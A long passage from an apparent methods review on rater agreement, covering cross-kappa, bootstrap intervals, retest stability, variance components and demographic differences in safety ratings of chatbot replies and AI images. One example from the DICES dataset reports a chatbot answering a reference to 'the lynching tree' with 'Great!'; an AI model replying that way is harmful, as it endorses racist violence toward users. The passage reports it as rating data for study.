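Recognising sympathy is probably easier to agree on than feeling it, but the Icelandic figures are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, had placed most of the comments that qualified for rating at either end of a 5-point scale, so most borderline cases were left out. In the same group's earlier work with randomly chosen comments, alpha for sympathy was only .08, though the raters and the question format also differed. The later website could also show raters how their answers compared with the model's. Raters were told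 to rely on their own judgment, but those who used this feature may have drifted towards the model's view, and so towards other raters.

Asking about the text doesn't guarantee agreement either. Fear in a comment depends on wording as much as sympathy does, but its alpha was lower. The experts in *HEART-felt Narratives* also rated the text rather than their own feelings, and reached only .21 for vivid emotions. A fairer test would ask the same raters, about the same dialogues, whether one character expresses sympathy and how much sympathy they themselves feel for that character.

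### Repeating the ratings with a second pool

Wong and colleagues argue that a fixed cutoff suits studies in which two trained students rate balanced material. Crowd workers are more diverse, many questions are now more subjective, and the events of interest are often rare. They write that many creators of large datasets, faced with a rigid cutoff, have stopped reporting reliability. They propose having a second pool of raters judge the same items and using the result as the benchmark.

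The central measure, cross-kappa, is built like alpha:

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}$$

To get $d_o$, researchers pair every rating from the first pool with every rating of the same item from the second, and average the disagreement. For $d_e$, they pair ratings from the two pools regardless of item. They never compare two ratings from the same pool. Because the measure extends Cohen's kappa, it allows the two pools to use each point on the scale at different rates.

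If raters within each pool disagree a lot, cross-kappa will be low even when the pools are alike. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the geometric mean of the two pools' own reliabilities:

$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the inter-rater reliabilities within the two pools. A perfect repetition would give a result of 1. The result also approximates the correlation between the two pools' average scores for each item, corrected for random error in those averages.

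They tried this on four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. The raters were in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, and the videos, platform and instructions were the same in each city.

| Emotion | Pools | Reliability within each pool | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | .51, .52 | .47 | .91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | .12, .12 | .08 | .69 |
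| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | .45, .64 | −.03 | −.06 |

A cutoff of .6 would reject the ratings of sadness, although raters in both cities saw sadness in much the same videos. It would accept the ratings of contentment from Kuala Lumpur, where raters agreed well with one another but not at all with raters in Mexico City. For contemplation, reliability was .05 in Mexico City, .12 in Budapest and .75 in Kuala Lumpur, so only the Kuala Lumpur ratings would pass.

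Suppose a second pool of raters scored the turns in *Words Like Knives* and also had a reliability of .44. If cross-kappa were .42, the normalised value would be .95, and the two pools would largely agree about which turns were worse on average, even though individual raters differed. If cross-kappa were .10, the normalised value would be .23, and the original ratings would mostly reflect which raters took part.

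Wong and colleagues suggest having trusted raters, such as experts or the researchers themselves, judge a random subset with at least two ratings per item, so a team need not repeat all the ratings. If the crowd's reliability is much higher than the trusted raters', the crowd may have colluded or followed oversimplified instructions. If it is much lower, the cause could be vague instructions, uneven skill or a more diverse crowd. People with relevant expertise are a reasonable standard for harm, but felt sympathy has no such standard, so a second pool of raters can show only whether the result extends to other people.

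The method is a better guide than a verbal label to whether different raters would give similar ratings. It is still necessary to ask, as Krippendorff does, how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. Awe has a respectable normalised value of .69, but a decision based on one person's rating of awe would rest on something close to noise.

### How precise is an alpha?

A published alpha is an estimate from a limited number of items. James considers it essential to report a confidence interval, and a bootstrap is a simple way to get one. The researcher draws items at random from the data, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some items may appear more than once and others not at all, but all ratings of an item stay together. The researcher then calculates alpha for the new sample and repeats the process a few thousand times.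 The range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results is the confidence interval.

The first row below is the exact result of this procedure for Meg and Owen's ten items. The other rows use a large-sample approximation for the 100 messages on which two raters disagreed 20 times, and for 1,000 messages with the same proportions.

| Data | Items | Alpha | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
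| Meg and Owen | 10 | .10 | −.46 to .63 |
| Harmless and harmful equally common | 100 | .60 | .45 to .76 |
| Mostly harmless | 100 | .22 | −.02 to .46 |
| Mostly harmless | 1,000 | .22 | .14 to .29 |

With ten items, the data are compatible with anything from systematic disagreement to "substantial" agreement. Even 100 items leave a wide interval, especially when one rating dominates, and halving its width takes about four times as many items.

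When a study has to meet a minimum alpha, the lower end of the confidence interval is the figure to check. Krippendorff's twelve-item example has an alpha of .743, which is above the .667 minimum, but Gwet's narrower interval for it starts at .42. The Icelandic alpha of .53 for sympathy comes from only 63 comments with two or more ratings. If each comment had two ratings and "yes" and "no" were equally common, the interval would run from about .32 to .74, which includes the alpha of .43 for fear. The fear figure comes from only 48 comments.

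Wong and colleagues point out that resampling items is limited because it treats the pool of raters as fixed. So no one could have anticipated the .75 in Kuala Lumpur from an interval calculated from the Mexico City ratings of contemplation.

For dialogues, the bootstrap should draw whole conversations, with all their turns and ratings, because turns from one conversation are not independent. The same two people rate all of them, and a strict rater is likely to be strict throughout. Resampling this way could determine whether the gap between the alphas of .44 and .34 in *Words Like Knives* needs explaining. Each alpha is based on roughly 1,400 turns, at about 12 per conversation. If the turns were independent and the ratings simply "problematic" or "not problematic", the 95 percent interval for the gap of .10 would be about .02 to .18. A correlation of only about .1 between turns in the same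 conversation would double the variance, and the interval would then include zero.

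## Separating differences of opinion from mistakes and unclear tasks

Alpha would not show why raters disagreed, even if it were exact. Finding out takes extra data, such as a second round of ratings from the same people or a written reason for each rating.

### Five sources of disagreement

Harvey and colleagues trace problems with ratings to five sources. The table applies their definitions to an example from *Words Like Knives*, in which a mother tells her daughter, "You should spend more time at home with me."

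| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the rater does not follow the instructions | A tired rater marks every turn with a swear word as very problematic and skips the rest | Retrain raters, give them feedback or remove them |
| Ambiguity: the instructions do not settle the rating | Raters have to guess whether a fair accusation counts as problematic if it hurts | Improve the instructions or the rating categories |
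| Impossibility: the item does not contain enough information | The daughter answers, "Like last time?", and nobody can tell from the dialogue what happened last time | Prepare the data differently, for instance with more context, or drop the item |
| Subjectivity: the rating depends on the rater's values, feelings or beliefs | One rater thinks a grown daughter owes a lonely mother her company, and another does not | Improve the instructions or the rating categories |
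| Identity: the rater is not the kind of rater the study needs | A rater asks a chatbot how much sympathy the mother deserves and submits its answer | Remove raters |

Zhang and colleagues, cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that people who run rating projects often treat all low agreement as error. Some rejected the work of large numbers of raters and did not pay them. When many raters disagree about many items, the cause is more likely to be unclear instructions or uninformative items than widespread carelessness, and new raters would have the same trouble.

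When raters disagree because the judgment is subjective, better instructions help if the team wants everyone to apply one standard, for example that pressure on an adult child always counts as problematic. They don't help if the team wants to know how much sympathy each reader feels.

Identity problems are the hardest to detect from agreement scores, because they can increase agreement. For example, two raters who paste the dialogue into the same chatbot will probably submit similar ratings, which raises alpha.

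Harvey and colleagues recommend adding a "this cannot be judged" option, an easy precaution that helps distinguish impossibility from ambiguity. A rater who chooses it for "Like last time?" has identified a gap in the dialogue that a forced choice between 1 and 4 would have hidden. To distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity, Harvey and colleagues recommend measuring retest consistency, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

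### Asking the same raters again

In a retest, raters judge the same items again later, without seeing their earlier answers. If two raters disagree about an item in the same way both times, they probably hold different opinions. Their first disagreement may have been accidental if their answers change.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) built this reasoning into the reliability-stability matrix, where reliability means agreement between raters and stability means retest consistency.

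| | Raters disagree with one another | Raters agree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Each rater is consistent over time** | Differing opinions: the item is subjective | The item is straightforward and the data are good |
| **Raters are inconsistent over time** | The item is ambiguous or difficult, or the raters did poor work | Systematic errors, or a change of values between the two rounds |

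They expected few items in the bottom right-hand cell, because raters who contradict themselves should rarely agree with one another. This could still happen by chance, or if a whole population changed its mind, as it might after a movement such as #MeToo.

To test the matrix, they took 50 items from each of four existing datasets, choosing ones on which the original raters had disagreed a lot. In the two social tasks, raters judged whether a message was offensive and whether a text was positive, negative or objective. In the two linguistic tasks, raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither (entailment), and whether an expression referred to something (anaphora). Thirty crowd workers in the United States began the study, and 16 completed all four tasks twice, two weeks apart.

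| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement within raters | Kappa between | Kappa within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | .05 | .27 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | .02 | .17 |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | .02 | .28 |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | .07 | .22 |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | .04 | .23 |

On average, raters contradicted their own earlier answer on about a quarter of the items. Measured by kappa, agreement between raters was barely above chance, partly because contested items were chosen, but even raters' agreement with their own earlier answers was only .23.

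The experiment failed to validate the matrix as a way of telling subjectivity from ambiguity. Two postdoctoral researchers labelled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. If the matrix worked, the subjective items should have had higher retest consistency than the ambiguous ones. Consistency differed very little between the three groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. The social tasks were also no more subjective than the linguistic ones. The subjective cell of the matrix held 20 percent of the entailment items but only 10 percent of the sentiment items.

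This study can't show that the idea is wrong, because it is small and the researchers' own labels, which served as the standard, were unreliable. Each item's retest consistency comes from 16 people. If 12 of them repeat their answer, the estimate is 75 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 50 to 90 percent, so many items could easily be in the wrong row of the matrix. Before the researchers discussed their differences, agreement between their labels ranged from .47 on entailment down to .02 on anaphora. The sample also contained only contested items, and some of the inconsistency may have come from inattention, as the paper acknowledges.

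Harvey and colleagues nevertheless repeated the recommendation in 2026, and *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) cites *Consistency is Key* for the claim that retesting helps to separate inconsistency from real variation. That wording is defensible because a retest does measure inconsistency, but it doesn't identify the cause. A rater may give a different rating the second time because the instructions are vague, because the remark can be read in two ways, or because they were paying more attention the first time.

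A similar experiment that did not favour contested items gave higher figures. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, asked German speakers who were fluent in English whether 96 texts were hateful, and asked again at least two weeks later. They analysed the 22 raters who passed every attention check. These raters agreed with themselves on 74.5 percent of texts (a kappa of .49) and with one another on 64.2 percent (a kappa of .28). Individuals tended to change their minds on the same texts that divided the group (a correlation of .62). A good part of the disagreement was therefore probably wavering, because raters with firm opinions would have given the same answer both times, even on divisive texts.

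Individual raters' self-agreement ranged from 20 to 91.6 percent. Answering a yes-or-no question by coin toss would give about 50 percent, so wavering alone does not explain the lowest rater's score. The attention checks did not catch the problem.

Rating blame is closer to making a moral judgment than to rating hate speech, and people's moral judgments also change. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants rated six dilemmas about sacrificing someone, then rated them again 6 to 8 days later. The two sets of ratings correlated at .66 on average. On a typical dilemma, 49 percent of participants changed their rating, by nearly two points on a 7-point scale, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint. If people's ratings of a quarrel change similarly, some pairs of raters who seem to hold opposite views on who was at fault would have agreed a week later.

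### Choosing an interval and a measure

The interval between rating rounds matters because raters may remember their answers. *Consistency is Key* reviewed the 56 papers in the ACL Anthology that reported retest consistency, and most of them repeated the items in the same session. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out the interval. In the two papers that compared several intervals, consistency fell as the interval grew. Retest consistency measured in a single session is therefore likely to be too high.

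Long intervals have the opposite problem, since raters can learn or change their minds. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied how rating work changes raters by having them look for techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after the main task. In such a design, low agreement between the two rounds may mean that the raters became more skilled.

The study also calculates alpha both between raters and between each rater's earlier and later labels. For comparisons within raters, alpha is better than percent agreement, which one very common rating can inflate just as it does between raters.

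A rater's consistency also depends on the question asked. Three times over several months, Shvets had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". Kappa between the expert's readings was .47 to .73 for where segments began but only .17 to .29 for their labels, even though the expert had designed the labels. In two of the myths, the expert often applied the same label one step earlier or later than in another reading, which counts as ordinary disagreement when kappa is calculated. The study had only one reader, so its results are a reason for caution rather than evidence about people in general. Someone who rereads a quarrel might likewise find the same turning points but describe them differently.

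Three families of language models repeated their labels far more consistently, with kappas of .50 to .85. Shvets suggests that labels as stable as the segment boundaries could be a sign that a supposedly human rater used a model. However, the models' runs were close together and the expert's were months apart, so the two sets of kappas are not directly comparable.

### Dividing up the variance

With repeated ratings, a team can go further than a two-by-two table and estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from psychology and survey research. The label that rater *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* depends on five terms:

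$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the interpretation of item $j$ that raters share, and $\delta_{ij}$ is rater $i$'s stable departure from it. The term $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $\rho_i$ is the rater's general tendency, such as strictness. The term $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers anything that changes between occasions, such as tiredness.

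Chew and colleagues illustrate the terms with invented ratings of offensive remarks. Two raters consistently disagree about "You're being ridiculous" because they have different thresholds for what is offensive, which is a difference in $\delta_{ij}$. Neither can settle on an answer for "Oh, that's just perfect" because they lack the context needed to interpret it, and $\beta_j$ represents this ambiguity. Both consider sarcasm offensive, but one keeps missing it in "Whatever you say, boss", and $\rho_i$ represents this error.

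For numerical ratings, a simpler version is enough to show the arithmetic. Each rating is the overall average plus four independent parts: one for the item, one for the rater's severity, one for how this rater sees this item, and one for the occasion. Difficulty has no separate part because raters will waver more on a turn that is hard to judge. The table divides the total variance, a measure of how widely the ratings are spread, among these parts for two invented studies.

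| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Item | .40 | .40 |
| Rater severity | .10 | .10 |
| Rater by item | .30 | .05 |
| Occasion | .20 | .45 |
| **Reliability of a single rater** | **.40** | **.40** |
| **Retest consistency** | **.80** | **.55** |

Two raters who judge the same turn share only the item part, so the reliability of a single rater is .40 in both studies. With many items and raters, alpha with the interval difference function would also be about .40. When one rater judges the same turn twice, only the occasion part changes, so retest consistency is .40 + .10 + .30 = .80 in Study A and .40 + .10 + .05 = .55 in Study B.

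Disagreement between raters accounts for .60 of the variance in both studies, but it mostly reflects stable opinion only in Study A. In Study A, half of that disagreement comes from how particular raters see particular turns, and another sixth from some raters being more severe than others. In Study B, three-quarters of the disagreement would come out differently on another day. A team that described Study B's alpha of .40 as a diversity of perspectives would be wrong, and could not detect the mistake from a single round of ratings.

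Nobody observes these shares directly, but they follow from three comparisons, each expressed as a share of the total variance:

- The covariance between different raters' scores for the same item gives the item share, .40.
- The covariance between one rater's scores for different items, taken from different occasions, gives the severity share, .10.
- The covariance between one rater's two scores for the same item gives .80 in Study A. Subtracting the other two leaves .30 for rater by item.

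The occasion share is what remains of the total. A mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates several sources of variance at once, does all of this in one step and handles missing ratings. When most turns get the mildest rating, the model should be a version for ordered categories, because the additive arithmetic assumes that ratings can move freely in both directions.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports a study in which participants rated photographs twice. For gender in unfamiliar faces, the average correlation was .79 between raters and .87 within them, so nearly all the stable variance was shared. For dominance, the correlations were .37 and .62. Leaving aside differences in severity, which correlations don't capture, about .37 of the variance in dominance ratings was shared, .25 was stable but specific to individual raters, and .38 was unstable. Dominance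 is a fairly good example of a judgment on which people have lasting differences of opinion, but even there the unstable part was larger than the part specific to individual raters.

Shen and colleagues collected only one round of ratings, so their data cannot separate raters' stable opinions from temporary variation in their judgments. If their alpha of .44 for problematic turns was calculated with the interval function, differences between turns account for about .44 of the variance. Retest consistency could then be anywhere from .44, if all the disagreement was temporary, to 1, if it was all stable. Having some of the same raters rate the turns again two weeks later would have narrowed this range considerably.

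### When raters agree more with each other than with themselves

In this simple model, retest consistency can't be lower than agreement between raters, because a rater has at least as much in common with themselves as with anyone else. But an Estonian study found that retest consistency was lower.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three raters scored 1,000 texts from 0 (completely objective) to 100 (completely subjective). Correlations between pairs of raters were between .53 and .63. Four months later, two of the raters rescored 250 of the texts. The researchers chose 220 of these because one rater's score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two, and the other 30 as less contested texts for comparison. In interviews, both raters said they recognised some of the texts but did not remember their scores.

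On the second pass, the two raters' scores correlated at .678. Each rater's new scores correlated less strongly with their own earlier scores, at .579 for one rater and .419 for the other. In the first round, no pair of raters had reached a correlation of .25 on these texts.

The researchers chose texts that raters had disagreed on, which explains at least part of this. Suppose a rater who would normally give a text about 40 carelessly gives it 95, while the others give it 35. That slip qualifies the text for the second round. Four months later, the rater gives it 40 and another rater gives it 35, so the two agree closely, but the first rater's own scores are 55 points apart. Choosing texts this way selects for first-round slips, which lower raters' consistency with their earlier scores but don't affect the agreement between the new scores.

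This probably isn't the whole explanation. Gailit and colleagues later recruited a fourth rater, whose scores on the full set correlated at .63 to .68 with those of the original three. On the 250 texts, the fourth rater's scores correlated at only .42 and .40 with the two returning raters' new scores. If the second pass had only removed slips, the new scores should have agreed better with an outsider's. Perhaps the returning raters had developed a shared standard, or perhaps seeing the contested texts together in one batch affected their scores. One of them suspected such an effect. After several subjective texts in a row, this rater had begun to look for signs of objectivity and to score the next texts lower.

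A team planning a retest should therefore draw a random sample of items and analyse any added contested items separately. *Consistency is Key* is less exposed to this problem because it chose items by how much earlier raters disagreed, then used new raters for both rounds of measurement.

Asking raters how sure they are cannot replace a retest, because raters can be confident and still disagree widely. The Estonian raters also marked each score as entirely, partially or not at all certain, and their certainty had almost no relation to how far apart their scores were (correlation −.09).

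### Asking raters for their reasons

Stable disagreement can come from a misunderstanding as well as a difference of opinion. A rater who takes "problematic" to mean "contains swearing" will make the same mistake in both rounds, and the variance calculation cannot distinguish that mistake from a settled personal view. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of why the rater chose the rating.

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) collected raters' reasons for their labels on 500 items of natural language inference, the task called entailment above. Earlier raters had given each item at least two different labels. Four raters, three of them master's students and one an author of the paper, could choose one or more labels for each item or answer "I don't know". They wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total.

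At least a month later, each rater read all the anonymized explanations for each item, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the raters who chose it still accepts their own explanation for it. This definition doesn't require an outside authority to decide the right answer, and it lets raters disagree as long as they stand by their reasons.

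In one item, the first sentence says newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. One rater labeled this a contradiction because the text mentions cents and not dollars. In the second round, the same rater rejected that explanation, which made the label an error. The explanation is indeed wrong, since the lowest price doesn't tell us the highest. But two of the other three raters accepted it, so a vote would have kept the label. Asking raters to reconsider their own labels can therefore identify different mistakes than asking their colleagues.

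| Labels included | Alpha | Explanations remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | .35 | 1,933 |
| Labels whose own rater still accepts the explanation | .50 | 1,712 |
| Labels whose explanation at least two of the other three raters accept | .69 | 1,601 |

Raters stood by 89 percent of their explanations and withdrew the rest. This reduced the average number of different labels per item from about 1.8 to 1.5. Mistakes were therefore common, but they explain only part of the disagreement.

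Removing labels that other raters reject is bound to raise alpha, so the .69 doesn't predict how well four new raters would agree. The .50 is more informative because raters could keep a label without anyone's approval. But they had just read their colleagues' explanations, and some may have given up a reasonable view because someone else argued the opposite view better.

For ratings of a quarrel, the method would work best on harm. If a rater gives "Do what you like, I'm used to being alone" a harm rating of 1 because "she stays polite", the rater has misunderstood something, and other raters can point this out. For felt sympathy, only the rater's own second judgment is relevant, though the reason given can still reveal a mistake, such as confusing the mother with the daughter.

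Writing reasons may also change the ratings. Gailit and colleagues discouraged their raters from explaining their scores because they wanted an overall impression, not a search for telltale adjectives. Writing reasons also takes considerable time. For the 500 items, each of the four raters spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. A team with thousands of turns could ask for reasons on a random sample.

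### What the model found in these data

Chew and colleagues applied their model to the same 500 items and found that whether errors varied more between items or between raters depended heavily on the definition of an error. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, items differed much more than raters did, with standard deviations of .74 and .30 on the model's scale. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of such an error, but a strong link was almost guaranteed because the measure of ambiguity came from the labels themselves. When they instead counted explanations that their own writers later rejected, the standard deviation was 1.19 between raters and only .05 between items. Raters were also less likely to reject their own explanations on ambiguous items, which fits the idea that they had coherent readings of their own.

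A further analysis covered every judgment of every explanation and divided the variance as follows.

| Source of variation in whether a judge accepts an explanation | Variance |
|---|---|
| The judge | 1.16 |
| The item | .94 |
| The particular pairing of writer and judge | .23 |
| The writer | .02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in these data mostly reflects stable differences between people rather than noise around a single correct answer. The evidence for this is mixed. By their own criterion, the variances for the writer and the pairing should be much larger than the variance for the item, but both are much smaller. The variance for the judge is the largest, which means that some of the four raters were far readier than others to accept any explanation. This difference in strictness is stable, but it need not involve rival interpretations of the sentences. The variance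 of .23 for pairings is the best evidence that some raters think alike, but in four of the 16 pairings raters judged their own explanations. If people favour their own reasons, that alone would produce some of this variance.

Four raters on one task are also too few to establish how people in general differ. Chew and colleagues describe their diagnostic as evidence of real variation in interpretation, not proof. They point out that two raters may approve each other's reasons because both rely on the same shortcut.

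## Checking whether disagreement follows rater background or missing context

A rater's written reason can show that one person misread one item. To find out whether whole groups read the material differently, a team has to know something about its raters, such as their age or profession, and check whether raters who share a trait agree more with each other than with the other raters. The team can check the effect of context the same way, by comparing raters who read the same background information with raters who read something else.

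### Comparing agreement within and between groups

Suppose three parents and three people without children read ten turns of a quarrel between a mother and her daughter. Each rater marks three turns as harmful.

| Rater | Turns marked harmful |
|---|---|
| Ana (parent) | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ben (parent) | 1, 2, 4 |
| Cal (parent) | 1, 3, 5 |
| Dee (no children) | 1, 2, 6 |
| Eli (no children) | 1, 6, 7 |
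| Fay (no children) | 1, 4, 6 |

Two raters from the same group agree on 77 percent of turns on average, compared with 67 percent for two raters from different groups. To check whether this ten-point gap could be due to chance rather than parenthood, we can compare it with the gaps from the other nine ways of dividing the six raters into threes. None of those gaps exceeds 4.4 points. If parenthood had no effect, the real grouping would still have a one in ten chance of producing the largest gap, so the p-value is .10. This is the lowest p-value possible with two groups of three. Eight raters, four in each group, allow 35 divisions and a p-value as low as .03.

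A permutation test can check whether disagreement follows rater background. A computer shuffles the background profiles among raters many times, keeping each person's ratings together. Shuffling individual ratings would be a mistake because a strict rater is strict throughout, and the test would count one person's habits as many independent pieces of evidence. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) bases its method for comparing groups of raters on this test.

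Their main measure is the group association index, or GAI:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and everyone else}}$$

The GAI divides a group's alpha by cross-kappa, a measure from Wong and colleagues that compares ratings only across two pools. A GAI of 1 means that group membership makes no difference, and a value below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with one another. In the example, alpha is .39 for the parents and .54 for the others, and cross-kappa is .21, so the two GAIs are 1.9 and 2.6. Both are well above 1, but the evidence for a group difference is weak (p = .10).

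GAI is a ratio, so it can also be large when both of its parts are small. In D3, a collection of social media comments that over 4,000 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness, raters over 50 from the Chinese-speaking world and its neighbours had a GAI of 2.2. Their alpha was only .137 and their cross-kappa .061, so they agreed little with each other and even less with other raters.

Testing many groups is likely to produce false positives, since about one test in twenty will be significant at the .05 level by chance when there is no real difference. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore mark which results remain significant after a correction for the number of tests.

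### Safety ratings of chatbot replies and AI images

The DICES dataset (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, *DICES Dataset*, 2023) suits this test unusually well. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In the part with the most balanced mix of raters, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. A "yes" to any question marked the conversation as unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as suspicious speed or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104.

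Prabhakaran and colleagues found the following agreement on these conversations.

| Group | Raters | Alpha within the group | Cross-kappa with everyone else | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 57 | .160 | .175 | .92 |
| Men | 47 | .187 | .175 | 1.07 |
| Latine raters | 22 | .215 | .189 | 1.14 |
| Latine women | 12 | .238 | .199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | .213 | .188 | 1.13 |
| White men | 9 | .218 | .173 | 1.26 |
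| White women | 16 | .114 | .152 | .75 |
| Asian women | 9 | .073 | .134 | .54 |

Neither gender nor age had a significant effect by itself. Several combinations of race and gender did, but only the GAI for White men remained significant after the correction, and that group had only nine men. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute these men's cohesion to their calling conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. This can't be the whole explanation, because alpha already corrects for how often raters use each answer.

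The most cohesive group, Latine women, had an alpha of only .238, so recruiting raters of a single race and gender would not have brought agreement near Krippendorff's minimum of .667.

How groups rank on agreement also depends on the measure. White raters' alpha was .145, among the lowest for any racial group. But when Aroyo and colleagues measured the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed significantly more than the others.

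Professional training may matter more than demographics. A safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of the 350 conversations. The expert called 30 percent of the conversations unsafe when the crowd called them safe, and the reverse happened on 4 percent. Experts can also disagree among themselves. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) reports that psychiatrists could not agree reliably on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to their professional frameworks rather than their demographics.

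*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger successor to DICES that covers AI-generated images. In the study, 637 raters in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity judged 1,000 images together with the prompts that produced them. Overall inter-rater reliability was .24, though the researchers had favoured images that earlier raters had disagreed about. The table gives the probability that a rater from the first group scored an image as more harmful than a rater from the second, with .5 meaning no difference.

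| Comparison | "How harmful do you find this?" | "How harmful would others find this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | .55 | .52 |
| Black and White raters | .57 | .53 |
| Generation Z and Generation X | .503 | .502 |

All six differences are statistically significant, but with almost 32,000 responses, even small differences can be significant. The differences are smaller when raters predict other people's reactions, so part of the group difference is in how people themselves react to an image. Narrower groups were sometimes more cohesive. For example, the GAI was 1.39 for Black raters in Generation Z, compared with 1.04 for Generation Z as a whole.

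Small differences between rater groups can still change a safety decision. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters per image. Of the 450 bias-related images, panels of only South Asian, only Latinx or only Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would probably have passed.

Ratings of text also differ by rater background. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), men rated language models' responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated the responses as 58 percent more sensitive than White participants did. The study modeled odds, so these percentages are probably differences in odds rather than in points on the scale.

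### How groups can differ while alpha barely changes

One DICES conversation shows that rater groups can differ greatly even when raters within each group also disagree a lot. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies "Great!" and promises to be there when the user returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70 percent of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters.

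At those rates, two Black raters would agree 58 percent of the time on whether the conversation was unsafe, and two White raters 54 percent. A Black and a White rater would agree 44 percent of the time. A difference of 34 points between the groups' opinions therefore produces a gap of only 12 points in agreement. For any yes-or-no rating, if shares *p* and *q* of two groups say yes, then

$$\text{average agreement within groups} - \text{agreement between groups} = (p-q)^2$$

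Because of the square, a difference of 10 points in opinion changes agreement by a single point.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined DICES and two collections of offensiveness ratings. Raters from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than raters from different groups, while overall agreement was 63 to 71 percent. No single characteristic, such as gender or region, explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation between raters of the same item, and in DICES the maximum was 1.7 percent.

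Removing 1.7 percent of the disagreement would raise an alpha of .17 to only about .18, so demographics are a poor explanation for the low agreement in DICES. But groups can still differ noticeably on individual items. If two groups are the same size and half of all raters choose a given label, group membership explains 1.7 percent of the variation when the groups differ by 13 points (56.5 percent against 43.5 percent), and 6.2 percent when they differ by 25 points. A team that reads "demographics explain 2 percent" as "the groups hold the same views" will miss differences of this size. Each percentage also covers only one characteristic, so it would not show an effect confined to, say, White women.

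Other work also finds weak links between demographics and individual ratings. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports an association of .17, on a scale from 0 to 1, between political ideology and labeling an election-related post as hate speech. Squaring .17 gives about 3 percent of the variation. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that knowing a single demographic characteristic did not significantly improve predictions of people's answers, except on an opinion survey, where politics and religion helped most.

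*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports a more extreme figure, attributing 92 percent of the variance in sexism labels to the tweets and the remaining 8 percent to demographics and random error combined. This figure is less trustworthy because it is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the majority label among men matched the majority label among women only 74 percent of the time.

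Averaging ratings makes group differences easier to see because raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. Wang and colleagues show that if the quirks are independent, their contribution to the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of raters. Most studies have too few raters to benefit much from this. With 25 raters in each group and an item that divides each group evenly, the difference between the shares choosing a given label has a standard error of 14 percentage points. A team can estimate group differences more precisely by pooling many items, but two raters per item, as in *Words Like Knives*, are far too few to show how groups differ on a particular turn.

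### Agreement can depend on who is in the team

Raters can differ consistently in ways that no demographic label captures. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), five raters looked for enthymemes, arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, in 1,482 tweets about immigration and COVID-19. All five had the same guidelines, attended the same introduction and received feedback on a practice batch. They then worked in overlapping teams of three on batches of about 185 tweets.

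| Team | Alpha for each batch | Percent agreement for each batch |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1, 2 and 3 | .753, .693 | 91.0, 85.7 |
| Raters 2, 3 and 4 | .544, .381, .324 | 80.5, 72.8, 74.8 |
| Raters 3, 4 and 5 | .280, .218 | 56.8, 51.9 |

Pastor and Oostdijk conclude that the spread comes mainly from the make-up of the teams, not from the tweets. The best evidence is a separate set of 186 tweets that all five people rated. Raters 1, 2 and 3 agreed well with one another, with kappas as high as .803, while raters 4 and 5 agreed less with everyone. The content cannot explain this, since all five rated the same tweets.

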